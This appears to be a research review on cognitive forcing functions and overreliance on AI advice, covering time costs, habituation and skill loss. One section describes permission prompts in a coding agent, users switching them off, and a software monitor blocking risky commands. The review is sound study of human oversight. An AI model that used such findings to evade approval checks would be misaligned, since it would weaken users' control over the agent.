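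In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half of the groups saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that turned red after 60 seconds on a puzzle. In the table, "poor advice" includes wrong and inferior medicines.

| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 seconds | n/a |
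| Advice shown immediately | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| Answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 seconds | n/a |
| Advice shown immediately | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without timers, answering first made no significant difference to any outcome. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the puzzles were so unfamiliar that everyone was already thinking analytically. With timers, people who answered first followed poor advice much less often but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their scores were not significantly higher.

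Whether answering before seeing the advice is worthwhile depends on how much time is available. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice immediately completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first completes about 22 and scores about 17. Answering first might be slightly better for a doctor who has enough time for all her patients. If patients are still waiting when her shift ends, answering first means she treats fewer of them.

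Spending more time on a decision doesn't guarantee a better one. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotating clinical text spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong, yet were still less accurate on them. They also describe work by Cao and colleagues on time pressure when people answer before seeing the AI's advice and then reconsider. Giving people less time to form a first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. A hospital that uses this method to reduce overreliance could therefore cause underreliance if it rushes staff when they reconsider.

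### What an avoided error costs

Few experiments on forcing functions have measured time this carefully.

| Design | Study | Extra time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Swaroop and colleagues, two experiments | 3 to 17 seconds |
| Advice on request | Buçinca and colleagues | Not measured |
| Wait before the advice | Buçinca and colleagues | Up to 30 seconds by design, actual time not measured |
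| Pause after the advice | Srinivasan and Thomason | Up to 10 seconds by design |
| Questions about an AI's plan | Ghosh and colleagues | Not analysed |
| Checklist after each case | O'Sullivan and Schofield | About 11 seconds |
| Opening a source | Kim and colleagues | About 62 seconds |

The last figure compares people who chose to open a source with people who did not, so existing differences between the two groups may explain part of it. Swaroop's review of earlier work mentions a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which answering before seeing the advice took no longer than seeing it immediately.

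The evidence on effort is also weak. Neither the forcing functions in the 2021 experiment nor the questions about AI plans significantly increased perceived workload, but in both cases participants rated their workload on five-point scales, which could easily miss a small burden that adds up over a working day.

A 30-second wait on each of 100 decisions adds up to 50 minutes. The next table shows how the wait would affect accuracy if it had the average effect of the three forcing functions in the 2021 experiment. On average, those functions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. The experiment did not establish that the wait alone had this effect.

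| The AI's error rate | Errors avoided when the AI is wrong | Errors added when it is right | Minutes per error avoided | Minutes per error avoided, after subtracting those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.75 | 53 | No net gain |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.5 | 26 | No net gain |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.0 | 13 | No net gain |
| 25% | 4.75 | 3.75 | 11 | 50 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 3.0 | 7 | 11 |

With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, a radiologist would wait 53 minutes and make five new errors for each AI error she avoided. Even at 25%, close to the break-even point, a net reduction of one error would take 50 minutes.

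She would lose at most 50 minutes, because the wait may overlap with work she would have done anyway. If she normally studies an image for 20 seconds before looking at the advice, a 30-second wait delays her by 10 seconds, or about 17 minutes over 100 cases.

Waiting only in selected cases saves much more time. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, the selective trigger leads to 125 waits, which take about 63 minutes in total, compared with more than eight hours for waiting every time. That is 11 minutes per error avoided, but still about an hour per error avoided after subtracting the errors added.

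### People who habitually overrely

Averages may hide that some people need forcing much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. The habit was stable, since behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the last ten. With AI help, the half who followed poor advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, but the other half did not.

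Among participants who saw a random mix of the designs under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. Other participants were about as accurate with either design, and faster when they saw the advice immediately. This suggests requiring only overreliers to answer first, and only on hard cases.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The analysis was exploratory and, judging by the group sizes, covered roughly 23 overreliers, who each saw only about four hard puzzles with each design. Swaroop and colleagues also identified the overreliers from the same session. People who did badly when the advice appeared immediately were more likely to land in the half classed as overreliers, which exaggerates the benefit of any other design.

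The follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), did not test the idea directly. It used probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice, to identify people who over-relied on the AI. Two probes were enough to classify people correctly 92% of the time. A hospital could use probes safely only on old cases with known answers, because wrong advice about a current patient could harm that patient.

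In the second experiment, with 526 people, the personalised system showed overreliers the advice immediately when the AI was right or nearly right, and gave them no advice when the AI was wrong. It never made them answer first. They scored 3 percentage points above the AI with this system and 3 points below it when they always saw the advice immediately, and took about the same time in both cases. But like the system that learned which help to give, the personalised system required information about when the AI was wrong.

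Overreliers did worst with a random mix of no advice, immediate advice and answering first, scoring 10 points below the AI. Part of that loss must come from the puzzles without advice, so the result doesn't show that answering first harmed them. But it also doesn't confirm the gain from 55% to 70%.

### Traits, expertise and confidence

In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by about a quarter, both in the half of the sample with higher need for cognition (how much a person likes to think) and in the half with lower. The researchers had raised the concern that forcing functions could widen the gap between these groups if they mainly help people who already like to think.

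Later studies give the concern limited support. De Jong reports that the 2025 experiments on partial explanations found similar effects of need for cognition. In the study of psychiatric emergencies, forcing also failed most clearly among low scorers, but it did not significantly reduce bias in the whole sample either.

Studies have not consistently found that people with a low need for cognition overrely more. In the 2021 study, they overrelied less when given explanations alone. In the 2023 alien experiment, overreliers had a slightly lower need for cognition, but the difference was not significant. It was significant in the first experiment of the 2025 follow-up (p = 0.038), but not in the larger second one (p = 0.13).

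Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider different opinions, looks more promising. Overreliers scored significantly lower on it in the second experiment of 2025. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of questions about AI plans, it also predicted behaviour better than the type of question did. Surprisingly, open-minded people were less likely to change their rating of the AI's work after the questions (odds ratio 0.60), as were people more familiar with generative AI (0.70). They may have judged the work more carefully the first time and so had less reason to change their rating.

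Experts are more likely to know enough to use a prompt well, which may be why reflection helped the medical residents but not the students. But experts may also need the prompt less, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that they may pay less attention to the AI after spending time on their own answer. Communications of the ACM mentions research by Susanne Gaube in which highly experienced users could distrust AI too much, and it would be a mistake to make such users more sceptical.

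Overreliers' answers in the alien experiments fit a lack of motivation better than a lack of confidence. They reported putting in less effort and feeling that they had less choice about doing the task. They rated their competence no lower than other participants rated theirs, and if anything slightly higher, perhaps because following the AI made the task go smoothly. In the partial-explanation experiments, participants did engage more when they felt capable, as we would expect if confidence in one's own skill encourages people to think for themselves.

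Research has not established that the people most prone to defer to AI benefit least from cognitive forcing. The answer may depend on how researchers identify these people. Studies that identify them by need for cognition tend to support the claim, while the small analysis of people who actually overrelied points the other way. Most of these comparisons test each group separately, but the claim requires testing whether the benefit differs between groups.

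### Work under production targets

Employers often buy AI tools to get more decisions per hour, and forcing functions reduce that number. De Jong argues that professionals with productivity targets have little time for reflection and may ignore steps they think unnecessary. De Jong adds that they may stop using the steps altogether if a rival tool offers the same advice without the delay. Riva is more hopeful about medicine and law. He told Communications of the ACM that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept friction, whereas consumers usually abandon systems that make them think. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither comes with measurements of professionals using a forcing function with AI advice.

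The closest evidence is mixed. In the antibiotic trial, requiring clinicians to give written reasons still had an effect after 18 months, although they could avoid the requirement by cancelling the order. Users of AI agents who faced hundreds of approval prompts per session sometimes turned the prompts off.

Targets may also change how people work after the time pressure ends. In a first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who began without timers became significantly faster after a timed block, and stayed faster when the timers were removed. The participants were laypeople in a single session, but a hospital that suspends its targets for difficult cases should check whether its staff slow down.

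## What happens with repeated use

In the 2021 meal experiment, each participant saw a given forcing function 13 times, including the practice question. If it appeared with every mammogram, a radiologist who reads 100 a day would see it 13 times in about an hour and more than 20,000 times in a year.

There is very little direct evidence on whether the benefit of a forcing function lasts or shrinks with repeated use. People often claim that it shrinks, which is plausible, but De Jong bases this expectation on research into warnings and notes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. *AI Watchdog* likewise says that the evidence favoring forcing over explanations comes from "single-shot decision tasks". The written-reasons prompt in the antibiotic trial was still working after 18 months, but it involved no AI advice.

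### Four reasons an effect could fade

Suppose a tool requires a radiologist to name the image feature that supports the suggested category. After two months, she accepts more wrong suggestions than she did in the first week. She may have habituated to the prompt and stopped noticing it. She may have learned that the software always accepts "irregular edge" as an answer. She may have seen so many correct suggestions in a row that checking seems pointless. Or she may be tired, in which case she would also do worse on images without AI advice.

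These explanations predict different responses to a change in her work. The table shows what should happen to her handling of wrong suggestions.

| Change | If she has habituated | If she has learned a quick way through | If her trust has grown | If she is tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks different but asks the same thing | Improves | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
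| The prompt asks for something different | Improves | Improves | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| She sees the AI make an obvious mistake | Stays the same | Stays the same | Improves | Stays the same |
| She has a night's rest | Partly improves | Stays the same | Stays the same | Improves |

Real data would be harder to interpret, since a radiologist who has just seen the AI fail may also stop typing stock answers. Researchers would need to record how she responds to correct suggestions as well.

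Studies of repeated use would need a comparison group, because reliance on ordinary advice may also change over time. For example, people without forcing might accept 50% of wrong suggestions at first and 65% after two months, while people with forcing go from 35% to 50%. The gap would still be 15 percentage points, so forcing would prevent as many errors as before. Researchers who followed only the group with forcing would wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

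Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a formal way to handle this. They write about the effect of algorithmic advice, but the same definitions work for a forcing function:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect compares people who meet the prompt for the first time today with people who have never met it. The habituation effect compares people who have met it all along with people who meet it for the first time today. If the three groups have used the AI for equally long, their results after two months might look like this:

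| Experience with the prompt | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Never | 65% |
| First time today | 40% |
| From the start | 50% |

The immediate effect is −25 percentage points, the habituation effect is +10 and the overall effect is −15. Wang and Baiocchi use "habituation" broadly, so the 10 points would include both stock answers and fading attention. The trust people build from the AI's correct advice should largely cancel out, because all three groups have seen the same advice.

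One proposed way to measure the effects of repeated use is to randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. A common alternative is to randomise individual cases, but that gives biased results if earlier cases change how people handle later ones. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

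### Security warnings over days and weeks

Research on computer security warnings has followed people for longer. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Participants saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling. To separate habituation from fatigue, the researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day, because a tired person would pay less attention to those too.

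*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-day study of attention to warnings. The average number of times that participants' eyes settled on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed. The paper concludes that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones. Such experiments may help predict whether attention will fade, but this finding does not show how decisions will change.

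The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured decisions. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from a store that the researchers had secretly built. They had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

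| | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| The warning kept changing its look | 87% | 76% |

Trust, fatigue and the effort of rejecting an app should have been similar in the two groups, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings may have other causes. Rejecting a risky app meant looking for another, and nothing bad happened to students who installed one, so some may have concluded that the warnings did not matter. The analysis covered only risky apps, so it cannot show whether students became worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or just less cautious about all of them.

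The decline was slow. In the researchers' statistical model, each unchanging warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. At that pace, a rejection rate of 87% would fall to about 82% after 13 warnings and about 50% after 70. If people tire of forcing functions at a similar rate, an experiment as short as the 2021 one would detect almost no decline.

### Growing reliance on the AI

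People can also come to rely more on AI advice with repeated use when there is no prompt for them to get used to. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) concludes from his experiments that people are especially prone to overrely on AI when decisions are difficult and after repeated interactions with it.

The evidence on repetition comes from a 2023 experiment by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, reported in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* In it, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. The AI was right 80% of the time, with exactly one wrong prediction in every block of five biographies, so the researchers could see how overreliance developed.

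Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10, though practice may explain some of the speedup. Agreement with all predictions rose by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, which means people also accepted more of the right ones. It looks more like people became readier to accept advice than less able to judge it.

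To test whether fatigue was responsible, the researchers gave other participants only five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. Overreliance still rose in this group when the AI explained its predictions, but fell slightly when it did not. People with breaks also overrelied more on average than those without, the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue were the cause. But they complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have replaced fatigue with annoyance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, with 47 people spread over four conditions, could not settle whether fatigue or growing trust was the cause.

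Trust in an AI does not always rise with repeated use. De Jong describes work by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when the errors occurred. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes made people sceptical of later advice. The effects of a forcing function in its third month might therefore depend heavily on whether the AI made mistakes in the first week.

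### Permission prompts in coding agents

The largest recent body of data on repeated prompts comes from coding agents, though the company that published it has an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company's coding agent now asks for permission less often. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that they approved prompts without checking them, because most of the commands were probably safe.

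In a controlled test, an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Even if the decline is real, all four processes would produce it, because the testers had seen the same box dozens of times, had learned that one key dismissed it, had watched a long run of harmless commands and had been working for a while. They also had no project of their own at risk.

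Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans than at other approval requests. That may be right, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan can still be the wrong way to build something.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether, using options the interface provides. As of June 2026, 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. This is an extreme case of users learning the quickest way past a prompt.

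New users let an AI agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to an Anthropic analysis reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble, so fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. Nobody has shown that they interrupt at the right moments, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

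### How far these comparisons carry over

A user can dismiss a warning with one click, but most forcing functions demand more, so the two may lose their effect at different rates.

Of the three designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the button that reveals the advice is the most like a warning, because clicking it can quickly become automatic. A mandatory wait gives users the same time to think no matter how often they use it, and they cannot skip a required first answer. But as users come to trust the AI more, they have more reason to waste the wait or enter a careless answer. Such shortcuts are probably a bigger threat to these two stricter designs than habituation.

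Having to respond does not by itself keep people attentive. In the brain-scanning experiment, participants had to rate the severity of every warning, and their attention still declined. They could easily repeat their earlier ratings from memory because the same warnings kept coming back. A radiologist sees a new image each time, which might help her stay attentive. The app experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the permissions changed from app to app and students still rejected fewer risky ones over time.

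Forcing functions are also often compared to alerts in medical records, such as warnings about drug interactions. Wang and Baiocchi describe alert fatigue as a form of underreliance, since the doctor ignores the system's advice. A doctor who clicks through a forcing function does the opposite and accepts the advice. Override rates are also hard to interpret. A doctor who overrides nine alerts out of ten may have stopped reading them, or nine out of ten may be irrelevant to her patients. Only comparing her early and late responses to equally important alerts would show whether she has habituated.

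### Varied prompts, rarer prompts and planted errors

Varying the prompt is the best-supported way to keep people from ignoring it. In the app experiment, the changing warnings had 16 different looks, with a new set of four introduced every four days. Vance and colleagues also describe a 2007 laboratory study in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. However, the app experiment's three weeks are short compared with years of work, and a new colour will not help someone who notices the prompt but types a stock answer.

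For forcing functions, it would make more sense to vary what the prompt asks. The radiologist might have to name a supporting feature on one case and the best alternative category on the next. But she would have to notice the difference. In a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, only 14% of people who had repeatedly seen the same message immediately recognised when its content changed. Rotating questions also means using some that work less well, as the what-if questions about AI plans seem to have done.

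Rarer prompts address the cause of habituation more directly. In a later study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The overnight recovery in the scanning study also suggests that less frequent exposure helps. But fewer than five warnings a day were enough to produce the decline in the app experiment, so prompts may have to be very rare to avoid habituation. Rarer prompts also leave more wrong advice without a prompt, so their value depends on whether the trigger picks the right cases.

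Anthropic's solution was to have software review the agent's actions and block the risky ones. The software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, far more than the human testers did. The company does not report what share of safe commands the software blocked by mistake. This approach replaces the user's judgment on most actions instead of helping to maintain it, and it works only where software can recognise the danger.

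Planted errors are cases in which the organisation knows that the advice is wrong. Anthropic's test used one to measure attention. An organisation could also tell users straight away when they miss one. Seeing the mistake should interrupt their growing trust in the AI. No trial seems to have tested whether this keeps a forcing function effective over months. It could also lower trust too far and make people reject good advice, particularly if they thought the AI itself had made all the planted mistakes.

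To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 87% to 55% in the share of planted errors that are rejected, a hospital would need to plant about 28 errors early on and another 28 later. Detecting a fall from 87% to 76% would take about 190 in each period. A single radiologist would very likely notice that many, so the hospital would have to pool results across a department. It would also have to track responses to correct suggestions over the same period.

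## What users learn and keep when the AI is gone

A radiologist who has used suggestion software for two years may have to read mammograms without it if the system goes down or the hospital changes suppliers. Her accuracy will then depend partly on what she practised while she had the software. A forcing function that doesn't improve her accuracy while she uses the software could still be worthwhile if the reasoning it requires makes her better at the job.

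### Why effort might build skill

Some conditions that make practice slower and harder help people remember more later. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these desirable difficulties. Retrieving something from memory tends to strengthen the memory more than rereading does, and generating an answer tends to teach more than reading someone else's. A radiologist gets both kinds of practice if she names a category before she sees the software's suggestion, but gets neither if she only approves suggestions. The difficulty has to be one she can overcome, so she must already have learned the categories.

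A user's accuracy with AI help is weak evidence of learning, because it includes the AI's contribution. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which 69 novices aged 10 to 17 learned Python, some of them with OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Access to Codex raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test without Codex immediately afterwards, those who had trained with it scored 61.3%, and the others scored 62.9%.

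Learning should therefore be tested by how people perform without assistance, which employers seldom measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage logs record only what people do with AI. A hospital's radiologists could stay equally accurate with AI for years while their unassisted skill declined.

### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from AI advice while using it to make decisions. They took one idea from a navigation study by Dey and colleagues. People using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

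Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up three times, in three different questions. The first question measured what the participant already knew, the second came with help or feedback, and the third tested what the participant had learned. The researchers scored learning as a share of the possible improvement:

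learning = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Someone who went from 40% to 70% would score 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If a participant got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead.

In each of three experiments, every participant answered some questions with AI help, some with only the word "correct" or "not quite" after their answer, and some with that feedback plus an explanation.

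| AI design | Learning with the AI | Learning with feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people answer the current question, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than feedback alone. People had to work out which meal the explanation supported, so it also acted as a forcing function. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants.

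People learned nothing extra from answering before they saw the AI's advice, although this was one of the three designs that together reduced overreliance in the 2021 meal experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may lead people to reflect on what they already know, and so trust their own judgment more, without combining that knowledge with what the AI tells them. That would help them resist wrong advice but leave their knowledge unchanged.

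The failure is still puzzling, because people did learn when they received the same explanation as feedback on their answer. Perhaps they paid more attention to feedback than to advice from a program they knew could be wrong. The researchers also mention that participants may have thought the feedback came from human experts.

The experiments never compared the three AI designs directly, and a difference between the screens may have affected the results. Arrows pointed to the explanation in the design without a recommendation, and to the recommended answer in the other two. The AI was also always right. A wrong explanation might teach a false fact just as effectively, particularly to someone who has reasoned their way to the conclusion. The session took about six minutes, so the test could measure only what people remembered for that long.

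People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation alone than others (0.39 compared with 0.26). The difference was significant in a direct comparison of the two groups. Most of the evidence on who benefits from forcing lacks such a comparison.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human one

People can also learn from an explanation when the AI still gives a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed what the explanation was about. They argued that people who wonder why the AI chose one option usually want to know why it didn't choose the one they had in mind.

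Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice for her, pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

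The system produced such an explanation in four steps. One model chose an exercise using an expert's priorities. A second model, trained on laypeople's earlier answers, predicted a likely wrong choice. The system then compared the two exercises on each factor:

difference = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Suppose flexibility has a weight of 2, and pilates fits Natalie's goal fully (1) while resistance training does not (0). The difference is 2 in favour of pilates. If both exercises match her preference for indoor activities equally, the difference is 0 and the explanation omits that factor. Finally, a language model turned the remaining differences into sentences.

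The analysis covered 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the tasks.

| | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | n/a | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Own answer first, then contrast with that answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

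People who saw the contrast with a likely choice did significantly better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations. The comparison with the group that worked without AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI but apparently did not apply that rule to people working alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice again brought no benefit. An explanation that contrasted the AI's answer with the person's own should have been more relevant than one that contrasted it with a guess about what most people think, but people learned no more from it and felt less competent and less free to decide. It did not reduce overreliance either. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why someone's own answer is inferior may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. If so, a designer who adds a strong rebuttal to a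 forcing function could undo its benefit.

How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, so asking hospital staff whether a tool was making them better would provide little useful information.

### When help disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance that wasn't designed to encourage learning, in three online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it already had each problem and its solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. Others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

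| On the last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 26% of those working alone but only 3% of those with AI, who could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they used easy problems to screen people before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

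These results also don't show that people lost a skill they had before. Those without AI had just spent the session practising and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so part of the gap probably comes from practice that the AI users missed. Missing practice is much the same as harm for a student, though an experienced radiologist loses less by missing a day of it than a year.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI.

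| Reported use | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all (12%) | 89% | 7% |

The results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful, because people chose how to use the AI. People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems, while those who never had it solved 77%, even though both groups had much the same experience. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, although there was no significant difference on the easy problems at the start.

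A trial that assigned people to different kinds of help is better evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher during maths practice, but 17% lower than other students on a later exam without it. The trial also included a tutor with safeguards for learning, which Liu and colleagues say partly reduced the harm.

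### Keeping the AI's mistakes

People can also learn the wrong thing from an AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. Participants knew this rule and had practised it. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

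In the second of the three experiments, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people without it. After the AI was gone, the first group still misclassified 18% and the other group 5%. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% after it was gone. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never given advice on.

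In the second experiment, 58% of the AI's users had noticed that it made mistakes, as had 81% of all participants in the third. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to keep those mistakes from influencing people's own judgments.

Practising alone first did not protect people either. In the third experiment, half of the participants began without AI and misclassified 7% of the critical samples. When the AI's advice appeared, their error rate rose to 37%. Practising alone resembles answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, but these participants did so for a whole block of cases rather than for each case in turn, so they had no fresh answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

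Vicente and Matute describe the AI's influence as long-term, but the phase without AI came immediately after the phase with it. Participants may have adopted the AI's faulty rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. A test the next day would help distinguish these explanations, because participants who only needed time to readjust should have done so by then.

### Making novices work with generated code

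Programming students can now get a working solution from AI before they have thought about the problem. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents seven ways to make students engage with the solution. These included typing over each line, putting scrambled lines in order and fixing planted errors. In the most promising design, students had to say what the next step should do before the AI showed them the code for it.

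The first study tested all seven techniques and ordinary AI help on 82 students from a data structures course, who later wrote similar programs alone. In the second study, 42 students tried ordinary help and improved versions of two techniques.

| | Average score alone, first study | Average score alone, second study | Time with the AI's solution, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation shown at once | 31.5 | 57.6 | 8 minutes |
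| Explain each step before its code appears | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14 minutes |
| Predict what the finished code will do at each step | 54.1 | 64.3 | 21 minutes |

None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. With only 10 or 11 students per group, the first study could have missed a large benefit. But the technique that looked best in that study had the lowest average score in the second, after the researchers had improved it.

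The researchers nevertheless recommend explaining each step, mainly because this brought students' confidence in their own ability closer in line with their scores. The correlation was 0.26 (p = 0.017), compared with 0.16 for ordinary help. The difference is small, and the researchers do not report testing it. The p-value also fits 84 observations rather than 42, which suggests that the analysis treated two results from each student as if they came from different people. With 42 observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.10.

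### Tests after days or weeks

All the experiments described so far with designs that made people think tested participants in the same session. Abilities people show after ten minutes may not last, and a design that shows no benefit at first could still slow forgetting.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the 29 participants with AI scored 89% on a programming task, and the 26 without it scored 69%. On a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster, which suggests that the time to intervene is while they are working. However, remembering the details of a program is different from being able to write another one.

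Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. All of them attempted problems with an AI before being taught the material. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to spaced retrieval practice with AI, in which they had to recall the material at intervals, or to study with AI as they liked. The retrieval groups did better on the final test. They also put more effort into practice, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from retrieval itself and how much from the extra effort.

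*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a 2026 trial with 95 undergraduates in which guidance also mattered. Students who reviewed construction engineering with AI and a framework for prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used the AI without guidance scored 0.09 higher. In a medical education trial, a group with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam taken without it. So AI help does not always weaken later performance, especially when the purpose of the session is to learn rather than, as for a radiologist, to get through a list of patients.

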